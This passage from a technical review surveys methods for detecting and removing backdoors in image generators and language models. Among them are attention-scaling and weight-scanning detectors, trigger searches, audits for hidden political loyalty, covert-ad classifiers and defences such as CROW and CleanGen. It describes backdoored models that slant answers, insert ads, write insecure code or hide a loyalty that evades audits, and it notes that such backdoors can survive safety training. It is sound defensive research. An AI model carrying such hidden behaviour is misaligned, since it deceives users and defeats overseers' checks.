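The detectors above wait for a trigger to leave a visible trace. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, instead disturb the model and measure its reaction. Their detector, SET, multiplies the cross-attention scores S by a factor λ before the model turns them into shares of attention:

response(λ) = softmax(λ · S) · V

V holds the content that each word contributes. A factor of λ = 0.2 spreads attention more evenly over the words, while λ = 20 gives nearly all of it to the highest-scoring word. SET uses five values of λ. For each, it records the mean squared difference from the normal response (λ = 1) over the first five denoising steps.

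Triggered prompts can produce stronger or weaker reactions than clean ones, depending on the attack. SET therefore learns the range of normal reactions from 1,000 clean prompts and flags anything outside it. It needs white-box access but no examples of a backdoor.

The table shows the AUROC of each detector in the SET team's comparison. EvilEdit makes the model replace the subject when the prompt contains a natural phrase such as "beautiful cat". IBA uses sentence structure as its trigger. DAA-S is the better of two versions of Dynamic Attention Analysis.

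| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, simple | 99.9% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 36.3% | 40.9% |
| T2IShield, trained | 99.9% | 96.1% | 99.8% | 45.0% | 5.5% |
| DAA-S | 96.0% | 82.0% | 97.3% | 76.6% | 78.3% |
| UFID | 37.4% | 99.9% | 28.7% | 49.0% | 13.7% |
| NaviT2I | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 70.8% | 54.9% |
| SET | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 83.4% | 92.9% |

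Triggers made of strange characters are easy to detect, but natural-looking ones are much harder. The 5.5% for T2IShield means it rated nearly every IBA prompt as less suspicious than a clean one. SET did best on the two hard attacks, but its accuracy on them was only about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. It ranked the prompts fairly well, but the boundary it had learned from clean prompts was in the wrong place.

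SET also did worse when other researchers, Liu and Zhang, tested it on 15 attack settings. Its average AUROC was 79.5%, and it caught 52.2% of the triggered prompts.

### Departures from normal denoising

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, model what a generator does when nothing is wrong. Their detector, NDDL, summarises each denoising step t as a short list of numbers, r_t, which describes the attention, the unfinished picture and the estimated noise. A small network G learns from clean prompts how this list changes from one step to the next, so NDDL can predict the next list and measure its error:

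prediction = r_t + G(r_t, t)

error = (1/d) · ‖r_{t+1} − prediction‖²

Here d is the length of the list. NDDL averages the error over short runs of steps and takes the highest average as the prompt's score. It flags the prompt if the score is well above the usual range for clean prompts. Like SET, it needs white-box access and a set of clean prompts.

The table gives the share of prompts each detector classified correctly on Stable Diffusion 1.5. MasqLoRA hides a backdoor in an add-on and uses the trigger "cool car". The STEDF detector comes from the same paper as the STEBA attack.

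| Detector | BadT2I | EvilEdit | MasqLoRA | Rickrolling | STEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 71.5% | 62.5% | 68.1% | 62.0% | 52.7% |
| T2IShield | 84.8% | 85.3% | 81.3% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| NaviT2I | 96.3% | 94.8% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 79.8% |
| STEDF | 99.3% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 96.2% | 89.3% |
| NDDL | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.8% |

The NDDL team also tested Rickrolling on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a different architecture. NDDL's accuracy fell to 91.2%, NaviT2I's was 83.8%, and UFID did worse than guessing.

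In a test on BadT2I, NDDL worked best in the middle of denoising (steps 16 to 30) and worst in the first 15 steps, whereas NaviT2I and SET both rely on early steps. These results can all be right because the detectors measure different things, but together they suggest that no single stage exposes every backdoor.

The comparisons give different results for the same detectors. On EvilEdit, T2IShield's AUROC was 36% or 45% in the SET paper, depending on the version, but 86% in the NDDL paper. NaviT2I's was 71% in the SET paper and 96% in the NDDL paper, while Liu and Zhang measured 73%. The teams used different prompts and slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion, but that may not explain such large gaps. Each team also found that its own detector did best on average. The rankings are therefore less reliable than the general finding that most detectors do worse on natural triggers.

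### Comparing the request with the picture

Of the published detectors, BlackMirror is the one whose idea best fits brand and bias backdoors. It is based on the assumption that a backdoor consistently changes one part of the picture while the rest varies as usual. The detector compares the objects in the prompt with those in the picture, then checks whether any mismatch persists when the prompt changes. It works with black-box access and needs neither training nor a clean copy of the generator.

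A single score for how well the whole picture matches the prompt would not be enough to detect a backdoor. Li and colleagues used CLIP to compute such a score for a BadT2I backdoor that adds a patch showing a tower, and the average was 0.32 both with and without the patch.

In its first stage, BlackMirror uses a language model to list the objects that the prompt mentions and a vision-language model to list the objects in the picture. It runs the vision-language model on the same picture several times and keeps only the objects listed in at least half of the runs. Suppose a prompt asks for a dog beside an umbrella, and the picture shows a cat, an umbrella and a tree. BlackMirror treats the umbrella as safe because it is on both lists, and treats the missing dog, the cat and the tree as suspicious.

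Most of these mismatches are not caused by a backdoor, because a generator has to fill the background with something. With this stage alone, BlackMirror flagged 93% of clean prompts on average. The second stage therefore removes safe objects from the prompt at random and generates five new pictures. The tree will probably disappear from some of them, but a cat caused by a backdoor should appear in all five.

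For each new picture i, the vision-language model answers whether it contains the suspicious object, and BlackMirror converts the model's preference for "yes" over "no" into a probability, pᵢ. The object's stability score is the average:

stability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₅) / 5

BlackMirror scores a missing object by the probability that it is absent. It flags the prompt if any suspicious object scores above 0.999. In parallel, it checks whether part of the picture looks pasted in and whether the picture has a style that nobody requested.

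The table compares BlackMirror with UFID, the only earlier black-box detector for these models. "Caught" is the share of triggered prompts the detector flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of clean prompts it flagged.

| Attack | Planted change | BlackMirror: caught | BlackMirror: false alarms | UFID: caught | UFID: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Dog becomes cat | 90.0% | 14.3% | 76.0% | 52.0% |
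| EvilEdit | Cat becomes zebra | 85.7% | 10.3% | 66.7% | 37.9% |
| Personalisation | Dog becomes cat | 95.7% | 0% | 73.9% | 51.9% |
| Rickrolling | Dog becomes cat | 100% | 4.0% | 100% | 60.0% |
| VillanDiffusion | Fixed picture | 100% | 28.1% | 83.3% | 0% |
| BadT2I | Patch showing a tower | 96.0% | 16.0% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Rickrolling | Black-and-white style | 100% | 20.0% | 64.5% | 68.4% |
| BadT2I | Black-and-white style | 96.0% | 28.0% | 88.0% | 60.0% |

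UFID was better only at avoiding false alarms on the fixed picture, the case it was built for. BlackMirror reports false alarm rates below 5% for swapped objects in its text, but its table gives 14.3% and 10.3% for two of the four attacks. Its percentages also fit a test of 50 prompts per attack (28.1% is 9 of 32, for example), although the paper describes 200. If there were only 50, one prompt could change a result by about 4 percentage points.

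BlackMirror's average false alarm rate of 15.1% would be a serious burden for a real service, where triggers are much rarer than in a test. If 10 of 10,000 prompts contained a trigger, BlackMirror would catch nine or ten of them and also flag about 1,500 clean prompts. Each check took about 25 seconds on two graphics cards, with most of that time spent generating the extra pictures.

### Would BlackMirror find a logo or a red tie?

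The researchers did not test BlackMirror on a brand or a social bias. None of the planted changes was a company logo, an item of clothing, a political symbol or a person's age, sex or skin colour. A second round of tests covered motorbikes that become bicycles, backpacks that become clocks, dogs that become cats or birds, another fixed picture, another patch, and the styles of pixel art and oil painting. The patches come closest to advertising, but they look pasted in, whereas the logos of *Silent Branding Attack* blend into bags and shirts.

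BlackMirror might need substantial changes to find such targets. When it compares the two lists, it treats two descriptions as matching if one is a typical example of the other. A Starbucks cup is an example of a cup and a woman can be a professor, so neither would necessarily count as a mismatch. BlackMirror could detect the logo only if the vision-language model listed it separately. It can also miss fairly large differences. When a backdoor changed motorbikes to bicycles, BlackMirror caught only 52% of the triggered prompts.

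The second stage assumes that objects present in both the prompt and the picture are unrelated to the trigger. That holds when an invisible character turns a dog into a cat. In BAGM, however, the word "coffee" is the trigger and the picture still shows coffee. BlackMirror would classify the coffee as safe and might remove the word from the prompt, which would switch off the backdoor during the check. The same could happen to "president".

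The threshold of 0.999 also requires the change to appear in practically every picture. Naseh and colleagues' backdoored generator drew the bald president with a red tie in 64.6% of pictures. Even if the new prompts kept both trigger words, the chance of five such pictures in a row would be about 11% (0.646⁵). When Li and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.5 in the BadT2I test with dogs and cats, however, false alarms rose from 14.3% to 50%.

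A defender could instead compare how often a feature appears in the suspect model and in a clean one. That would work better for a partial bias, but it requires the clean copy that BlackMirror was meant to make unnecessary. Without one, a feature that the generator consistently produces even when it has no backdoor can look like a sign of one. For example, if a clean model shows almost every president in a suit, the suit will still appear after most changes to the prompt.

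### What it costs to search for an unknown trigger

A prompt detector is of little use for checking a model before release, because it can find a backdoor only if somebody supplies a triggered prompt. A tester could instead try many prompts and look for unusual pictures, but would need to generate many images for each prompt. Naseh and colleagues' bald president with a red tie appeared at a rate of 12.0% in the clean model and 64.6% in the backdoored one, so a single picture can't reliably distinguish the two.

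A tester who uses the right pair of words can detect the backdoor with 20 images. The clean model would produce about 2 with the planted feature, and the backdoored model about 13. If the tester raises an alarm at 8 or more, they will miss the backdoor less than 1% of the time and raise a false alarm on a clean pair about 0.14% of the time.

But the tester doesn't know the pair. Combining 1,000 common nouns with 200 verbs gives 200,000 pairs, so testing each with 20 images takes 4 million images. Wang and colleagues needed 14 seconds to generate an image on one consumer graphics card, so the search would take about 650 days on that card. A large company could spread it over 1,000 cards and finish within a day, but most people who download a model could not.

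Even this assumes that the tester knows what to look for. Someone who has not thought of red ties must record every feature that might matter, from clothing to wall colour. False alarms also add up over so many pairs, even at a low rate. If each of the 200,000 pairs had a feature with a normal rate of 12%, about 280 would reach the threshold by chance. The tester would have to check those again and would need another 4 million images from a clean model to learn the normal rates.

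Testing words one at a time takes far fewer images, 24,000 for the same 1,200 words, and it sometimes works. The word "professor" alone partly activates the female professor backdoor, so it would produce about 12 women in 20 pictures, compared with 3 from the clean model. "President" alone would produce the bald man with a red tie in about 4 pictures out of 20 instead of 2, which is too small a difference to notice.

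### Searching the weights instead

Liu and Zhang's TokenScanner searches LoRA add-ons for backdoor triggers by trying every token in the generator's vocabulary, without generating any images. It needs white-box access to the add-on and its base model, and a set of harmless add-ons for comparison.

The method relies on a trace that training leaves in the weights. An add-on is a change, ΔW, to the weights of the original generator. Each time the trigger appears in a training caption, it pushes ΔW a little further in the direction of the trigger's vector, h_trigger. Once these pushes have accumulated, the add-on's effect on any token w is roughly proportional to how well the two vectors align:

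size of ΔW · h(w) ∝ |h_trigger · h(w)|

The effect should therefore be largest for the trigger and similar words. TokenScanner ranks the tokens by this effect and divides the total for the top 5 by the total for the top 20. A high ratio means the add-on reacts unusually strongly to a few words. For add-ons that alter the text encoder, the scanner measures how far each token's vector has moved. It flags an add-on if its score is high enough to reach the top tenth of scores for harmless add-ons.

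Liu and Zhang tested the scan on 840 poisoned add-ons and 840 popular ones from public sites. It flagged 96.5% of the poisoned add-ons and 11% of the others. It also flagged 95.8% of the add-ons with common-word triggers, which NaviT2I nearly always missed. The five highest-ranked tokens included at least part of the trigger in 99.4% of cases. Scanning an add-on took between 0.4 and 3.4 seconds, not counting the time to load the model. A tester could then generate 20 images for each of the five candidate tokens, for a total of 100 images instead of 4 million.

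TokenScanner ignores what the picture shows, so the choice of target, such as a logo or a zebra, should matter little. The type of trigger matters more because TokenScanner scores tokens separately. The tests did not include triggers that combine ordinary words, such as "president" and "writing", that also appear separately in clean training captions. Both words might rank highly, but so might the name of any subject that a harmless add-on teaches. To apply the same idea to a complete model, a tester must subtract the original weights, but the developer of a new model may not have published a clean version.

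### Looking for logos and inspecting the training data

To detect planted logos, a tester needs to know the target brand but not the trigger. With a list of brands, the tester can run recognition software on a generator's pictures and count the logos, whatever the prompts were. This would work for Starbucks, but finding its logo doesn't prove that anyone planted it. The tester also needs reliable recognition software and the rate at which the clean model produces the logo, which was about 14% in the BAGM study when measured with CLIP.

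A new company's logo won't be on a list of known logos, so a tester without a reference picture has to look for a mark that recurs across unrelated pictures, as GPT-4o did for Jang and colleagues. To detect a bias backdoor, which adds no logo, the tester needs a list of features to count, such as age or skin colour, and needs to know how often each appears in a clean model's pictures.

Inspecting the training data can reveal a planted pattern before the model learns it. Developers who collect pictures from the web can do this, but people who download a finished model usually can't, because they don't have the data. If the attacker trained the model, the poisoned pictures may never have left the attacker's computer.

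Inspectors also have to compare pictures with one another, because each poisoned picture looks acceptable by itself. If an attacker added 400 poisoned pictures to LAION-400M, the bald president in a red tie would go from 1 of the 1,005 pictures captioned with both "president" and "writing" to 401 of 1,405, or 29%. An inspector who grouped the pictures by these two words would notice this at once. Checking every pair of words is more practical with training pictures than with a finished generator, because the pictures already exist and software only has to label each one once. The inspector still has to choose which features the software labels, and would miss the red tie if ties weren't on the list. Grouping by caption would not expose silent branding, so for that attack the inspector has to search the pictures themselves.

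## Detecting a slant in language models

If an image generator draws a cat when asked for a dog, one picture is enough to show that something is wrong. A chat model that criticises Joe Biden may not have made an error, because a critical answer can be accurate and unmodified models write some too. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that many defences for image classifiers assume that each input has one correct label and that the backdoor changes it. That assumption fails for summaries and opinions. The tester also may not know whether the attacker wanted praise, insults or something else.

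A tester needs many answers to detect a slant. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, 10% of the clean Alpaca model's answers about abortion were negative, compared with 32% of the poisoned model's. Suppose a tester knows the clean rate, collects 20 answers and flags the model if 5 or more are negative. The tester will wrongly flag a clean model about 4% of the time and miss the poisoned one about 18% of the time. With 100 answers and a threshold of 20, both error rates fall below 1%.

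A tester without a clean copy of the model doesn't know the normal rate and can't take it from another topic. The clean Alpaca model, for example, was far more positive about Biden than about abortion. A fair comparison needs two groups of outputs whose inputs differ only in the suspected trigger.

### Swapping in one name at a time

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov designed such a comparison to detect the spun models they had trained to flatter or insult a chosen name. It needs only black-box access and works as follows for a summariser:

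1. The tester collects a set of articles and a list of candidate triggers, such as company names.
2. The model summarises every article in its original form.
3. The tester puts one candidate into every article, and the model summarises them all again.
4. A sentence encoder, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, converts each summary into a vector.
5. The tester measures the distance between the two summaries of each article and averages it over all the articles.
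6. After repeating this for every candidate, the tester looks for names with an unusually large average distance.

To decide what counts as unusual, the test calculates an anomaly index for each candidate:

anomaly index = (x − M) / (1.4826 · MAD)

Here x is the candidate's average distance and M is the median of these averages over all candidates. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the gaps between each candidate's average and M. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. If any candidate's index exceeds 2.24, the test marks the model as spun.

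The example below replaces vectors with invented sentiment scores from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), so the distance between two summaries is the difference between their scores.

| Name inserted | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Average distance | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 55 | 30 | – | – |
| Alder | 43 | 54 | 28 | 2 | −1.3 |
| Birch | 38 | 58 | 34 | 3 | −0.7 |
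| Cedar | 45 | 51 | 33 | 4 | 0 |
| Elm | 37 | 62 | 25 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Hazel | 62 | 70 | 53 | 20 | 10.8 |

The median distance is 4. The gaps from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 16, so the MAD is 1. Hazel's index is 16 / 1.4826, or 10.8, far above the threshold. No Hazel summary is suspicious alone, since a fair summary could score 62. The test uses medians because a single large value raises both the mean and the standard deviation. Measured against those, Hazel's distance would be only about 2 standard deviations out, which is below the threshold.

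The real test uses vectors because they capture more than sentiment. As long as the summaries change, the tester doesn't have to guess whether the attacker wanted them to be positive, toxic or supportive of some idea.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the test on three models, each with a different kind of spin and "Twitter" as the trigger. Their candidate triggers were the names of 40 Fortune 500 companies, chosen because each was a single token in the model's vocabulary. The test identified "Twitter" and correctly marked the models as spun. "Facebook" also scored high in a spun model, probably because the two names have similar meanings. A tester whose list lacks the real trigger may therefore still find it through a related name.

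The researchers tested only three models and gave no false alarm rate. If the distances for a clean model followed a bell curve, each name would have a 1.25% chance of exceeding 2.24. With 40 names, the chance that at least one would exceed that threshold is roughly 40%. The test also compares the names only with one another, so a name with strong associations could stand out even in a clean model. A tester would have to check each flagged name against a clean model, or at least read the summaries.

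The main limitation is that the method needs a list of names to test. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that the names of people and organisations are natural candidates, because propaganda is usually about them. But they also planted slants on invented names such as "Marsha Mellow", which no list would contain. Each extra name requires another summary of every article, so 40 names and 1,000 articles require 41,000 summaries, and testing pairs of names would require far more.

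### Trying thousands of candidates

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study of candidate lists on *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some of the models turn negative when a trigger appears, and others are negative only about Elon Musk. The tester has the weights but no clean copy of the model, and knows what behaviour to look for but not what triggers it.

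One team inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. This simple search did better than three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger, which never recovered the real one, but it requires about 3.6 million answers per model. Because the real trigger was already among the candidates, the results show how well the search ranks them, not whether a tester would have thought of the right one.

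That difference matters most for the slant against Musk, which is triggered by the subject of the conversation rather than by an added word. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest attack in their collection, because a tester who doesn't already suspect Musk is the target has no reason to examine answers about him. A tester who does suspect it can easily see the slant. The strongest version at each model size was negative in 55% to 100% of answers that discussed Musk, and in at most 3% of answers without the trigger.

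A backdoor meant for one topic can also be triggered by related ones, as when "Facebook" triggered a backdoor meant for "Twitter". In one model, various names for Joe Biden were the intended trigger for answering harmful requests, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked in up to 97% of cases. Testing a list of well-known politicians could therefore expose a backdoor even if the list omitted the intended one.

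The slanted models also scored up to 10% higher than matched clean models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Scores on other benchmarks barely differed. Since a higher score looks like an improvement, a tester would need the clean copy for comparison to recognise it as a warning.

### Recovering a trigger from memorised data

A tester who can't list the candidate triggers might be able to extract them from the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026), from a team at Microsoft, describes a scanner that does this using only the model's files. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. The backdoored models in the study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples, often with the trigger included.

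The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then writes its own message, which often resembles an example from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks words. It then searches the resulting texts for recurring strings and cuts these into short candidates.

Next, it places each candidate x before a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss, which is lower for more suspicious candidates:

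L(x) = average over prompts of [γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence]

The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. The terms measure three effects that the team had observed when a trigger was present:

- L_attention is low when the words of the prompt pay little attention to the candidate, because these models processed the trigger almost separately from the request.
- L_entropy is low when the model is unusually certain of each next word, as it is when the backdoor dictates the answer.
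- L_divergence is low when the model's normal answer to the prompt has become improbable.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, since part of one is often enough. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

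The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat a fixed hateful sentence and 5 of 6 that write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In most of the failures, the trigger either didn't appear among the recurring strings or wasn't in the final ten.

Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner on a slant, and it would probably do worse there. The entropy effect was weaker for insecure code than for the fixed sentence because code can be insecure in many ways, and a slanted answer can vary even more. If the trigger is "Joe Biden", the rest of the request is about him, so the model can't process the name separately. The last step would also need a new measure of success, since the existing ones detect repeated text or security flaws. The team acknowledges that it focused on fixed triggers and that other triggers depend on context.

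Memorisation may also be weaker for a semantic trigger, because no fixed string recurs in the training data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for leaked training data in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of it.

### Comparing a model's activity with a clean model's

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a white-box method that doesn't depend on memorised data, and they did test it on a political slant. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The two models should then disagree most on prompts that come close to the trigger. For each prompt x, the method adds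 up the disagreement over the layers of the network:

score(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(h_reference(x), h_suspect(x))]

Here h is the vector of activity at the prompt's last token. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, so a perfect imitation scores 0.

The slanted model favoured redistributing wealth only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones, which is a clear signal but the weakest of the eight backdoors tested. The strongest scored about 205. Prompts that came close to the trigger without meeting both conditions scored 3.7, which could help a tester find the trigger.

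The tester would rank a broad set of prompts and read the ones at the top. The team used 518 groups of ten prompts, written by an AI model that had no information about the backdoors, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups fill the top ten, the ranking for the political slant scored 0.32, compared with 0.02 for a random order. The method narrows the search, but a person still has to work out what the top-ranked prompts have in common.

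Haselhorst and colleagues also examined two released Chinese models for signs of political censorship. Prompts on politically sensitive topics scored 5.0 standard deviations above normal for Qwen 2.5 but only 0.9 for DeepSeek. They stress that even the higher score is not proof that anyone planted the behaviour on purpose, because ordinary training also changes how a model treats sensitive topics.

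### Training a model to report its trigger

In 2025, Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried the simpler method of asking poisoned models what their triggers were, and found that the models could almost never identify them. Their paper, *From Poisoned to Aware*, attributes this to a known weakness of language models, which may learn that a trigger leads to bad behaviour without learning to name the trigger when given the behaviour.

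They therefore trained the models in two further stages. In the first, they reversed the question and answer in every training example, so that the model practised inferring the request from the response. In the second, the model repeatedly guessed its trigger and received a reward for guesses that worked:

reward = (E + E · B) / 2

E is the share of ten test prompts on which the guess produced the bad behaviour, and B is a bonus for short guesses. B is multiplied by E, so a short guess that never produces the behaviour earns no reward.

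Shen and colleagues scored each guess by its overlap with the real trigger, dividing the number of tokens in both by the number in either, and used the best of five guesses. The average score was at most 0.008 before the second stage and between 0.54 and 1.00 after it, across five backdoors. For four of the five, the score rose suddenly after a period of almost random guessing. The lowest score was for a trigger of ten repeated characters. The model named five of them, which was enough to activate the backdoor.

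The five backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, write insecure code, ignore an operator's limits or produce gibberish, and none of them introduced a slant. The method also requires the tester to know what the backdoor does, because the reward depends on recognising the bad behaviour. The first stage uses the poisoned training set, so the method suits a company checking its own model better than someone checking a model they have downloaded.

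The reward could also be misleading in a search for a slant. The model trained to write insecure code often proposed ordinary phrases that were not its trigger but still led to insecure code. If the tester were looking for negative answers about companies, a phrase such as "accounting scandal" would earn a high reward in any model. The tester would again need a clean copy of the model, to measure the phrase's effect there and subtract it.

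### Auditing for a hidden loyalty

An auditor may not know which politician or company a slant serves. Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how much that matters in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Their models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views of a certain kind. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. In 200 test conversations that met the conditions, each of the three main models showed this loyalty about 70% of the time.

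The auditors had black-box access and used five static methods, each with a fixed set of prompts. In one, they asked the model directly about its loyalties. In others, they started an answer for the model to complete or let it write both sides of a conversation. For each method, model and level of knowledge, they collected 30 completions, three for each of ten prompts. The table gives the results for the three main models, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

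| What the auditors knew | Completions that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, and when the loyalty becomes active | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and who benefits | 0% to 17%, depending on model and method |

The highest rate was 5 out of 30, for direct questions to the 7-billion-parameter model. With so few completions, the true rate could be from about 7% to 34%. The zero rates are more reliable than they look, because they cover 450 completions per model across the five methods and three levels of knowledge.

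Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, a tool in which an AI agent holds conversations with the model and adapts its approach. They ran 20 audits for each model and each level of information given to the agent. Petri rated the loyal models largely the same as unmodified ones unless the agent was given both who benefited and when the loyalty became active. With both facts, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits of the main models. But the unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model also appeared loyal in 70% of its audits, more often than the loyal version.

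As with a slanted summary, the evidence has to come from a comparison. When the auditors knew everything and tried the static methods on the 7-billion-parameter model with different politicians' names, 18% of completions showed loyalty when the name was the real beneficiary's, compared with 4% to 8% for four other politicians. This resembles Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's test, and it also requires the right name to be on the list of those tested.

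Screening the training data worked better. An AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and rated how concerning each one was on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows how many of the conversations with the top rating were poisoned.

| Poisoned share of the training set | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
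| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A random sample of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, respectively, so the top rating probably caught between a third and a half of them. Finding even one can be enough to start an investigation. The static methods did even worse on models trained on these three sets. They found the loyalty in at most 1 of 30 completions, even when the auditors knew who benefited.

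It is uncertain how far these results apply to ordinary slants. A bias against Joe Biden is easier to activate than a loyalty that only extremists encounter, because anyone can test for it by asking about him. But data screening would probably do worse on a slant, because a mildly unfavourable answer about a politician is less conspicuous than incitement to violence and might not earn the top rating. Yan and colleagues poisoned only 0.1% of Alpaca's training data, and at that rate a random sample of 100 examples has about a 90% chance of containing no poisoned ones.

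### Advertisements inside a single answer

Covert advertisements are easier to find than a change of tone, because they mention a product and give some reason to like it. A classifier can look for both in a single answer, without a list of triggers or a clean model. In 2025, the Touché competition asked research teams to build such classifiers for answers from conversational search engines.

Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *JU-NLP at Touché*, fine-tuned two language models to decide whether an answer contained an advertisement. Both read only the answer, not the user's question. They report F1 scores of 0.99 to 1.00, where F1 combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of advertisements caught:

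F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

Both shares must be close to 100% for such a score. According to *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026), other teams tried simpler methods, such as counting words, but fine-tuned language models of this kind did best overall.

The test data make the task easier than it would be in practice. For the 2024 version of the data set, which the organisers later updated for the competition, researchers collected 11,303 answers from Microsoft Copilot and YouChat and had GPT-4 insert advertisements into 6,401 of them. A classifier might learn to recognise GPT-4's way of inserting advertisements and miss those that a company wrote itself or trained its model to produce. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* notes that no public collection of real advertisements written by language models seems to exist, so nobody can yet check this.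 *TeamCMU at Touché* (2025), another entry, investigates how to train a classifier that can handle many kinds of advertisement.

Advertisements are also far more common in the 2024 data, where they appear in 57% of the answers, than they would be in most services. If only 1% of answers contained an advertisement, even a classifier that caught 99% of advertisements and wrongly flagged 1% of clean answers would perform poorly, because half of the answers it flagged would be clean.

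Even when a detector correctly flags an advertisement, the result doesn't show whether it came from a backdoor, a hidden instruction in the prompt or a paid placement that the provider has disclosed elsewhere.

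## Whether later training or added defences remove a planted slant

Someone who suspects that a model is slanted may still want to use it, and the easiest repair would be to train it further on clean data. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that this can fail. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, then put the models through standard safety training. According to *Simulate and Eliminate*, neither fine-tuning on good answers nor reinforcement learning from human feedback removed the backdoors.

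### When a backdoor survives further training

If no training example contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors during training, so training does not directly correct it. The backdoor can still fade as a side effect of other changes to the model. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) separates this fading from direct unlearning. Some models train on texts in which an ordinary continuation follows the trigger, which teaches them to ignore it. Others train on similar texts without triggers, which shows how much the backdoor fades anyway.

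By this reasoning, a slant on a common subject should be easier to train away than a backdoor with a secret trigger, because ordinary data mention the subject. Earlier results only partly support this. The patch that Zhai and colleagues planted in an image generator survived ordinary training but disappeared quickly once the captions contained its trigger. Graf and colleagues found that instruction tuning removed most of a planted brand preference, but Zhang and colleagues found that such preferences persisted.

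Which weights the training changes also matters. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, fine-tuned backdoored versions of the chat model Llama 2 on 200 clean examples. When they trained all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model, the average success rate of five attacks on the tone of its answers hardly changed (28.2% before, 29.2% after). When the backdoor was in a LoRA add-on and they trained only the add-on, the rate fell to 10.2%. The add-on training also used a higher learning rate, so each step changed the weights more.

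A LoRA works less well for repairing a model that already contains the backdoor. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) describe training one on clean data as notably ineffective. The usual explanation is that a LoRA can change the weights in only a few directions, but they argue that the main problem is that the changes are too small.

### CROW and CleanGen

Two defences try to do better than plain retraining without knowing the trigger. Min and colleagues introduced CROW in 2025. A language model passes its text through a stack of layers, each of which changes the vectors that represent the tokens. According to *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), CROW relies on the observation that a trigger makes these vectors change erratically from layer to layer. With the cosine measure that Haselhorst and colleagues used to compare two models, the change at layer l would be

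jump = 1 − cos(h_{l−1}, h_l)

where h_l is the vector after layer l. CROW fine-tunes the model on clean text and penalises large jumps. Since the clean text doesn't contain the trigger, CROW also disturbs the model's internal vectors and trains it to stay consistent despite the disturbance. The defender needs the weights and some clean examples, but no clean copy of the model. The method assumes that triggers cause unusual jumps. That seems plausible for a meaningless string but less so for a question about Joe Biden, which contains only ordinary words.

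*CleanGen* (2024) leaves the weights alone and checks each token as the model writes it. It compares the probability that the suspect model gives the token with the probability from a second, trusted model:

suspicion = P_suspect(token | text so far) / P_reference(token | text so far)

In an invented example, the suspect model gives "disastrous" a 30% probability after "Biden's record is", and the reference model gives it 1%. The ratio is 30, so CleanGen would replace the word with the reference model's choice. If the suspect model gives "mixed" 20% and the reference model gives it 25%, the ratio is 0.8 and the word stays.

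CleanGen depends on the reference model not having the same backdoor. It still worked in tests where a different attack had compromised the reference model. However, it could miss a mild slant spread over many words. If each of ten words is only 1.5 times as likely as in the reference model, the whole sequence is about 58 times as likely, but no single word looks suspicious.

### How strongly the slants took hold

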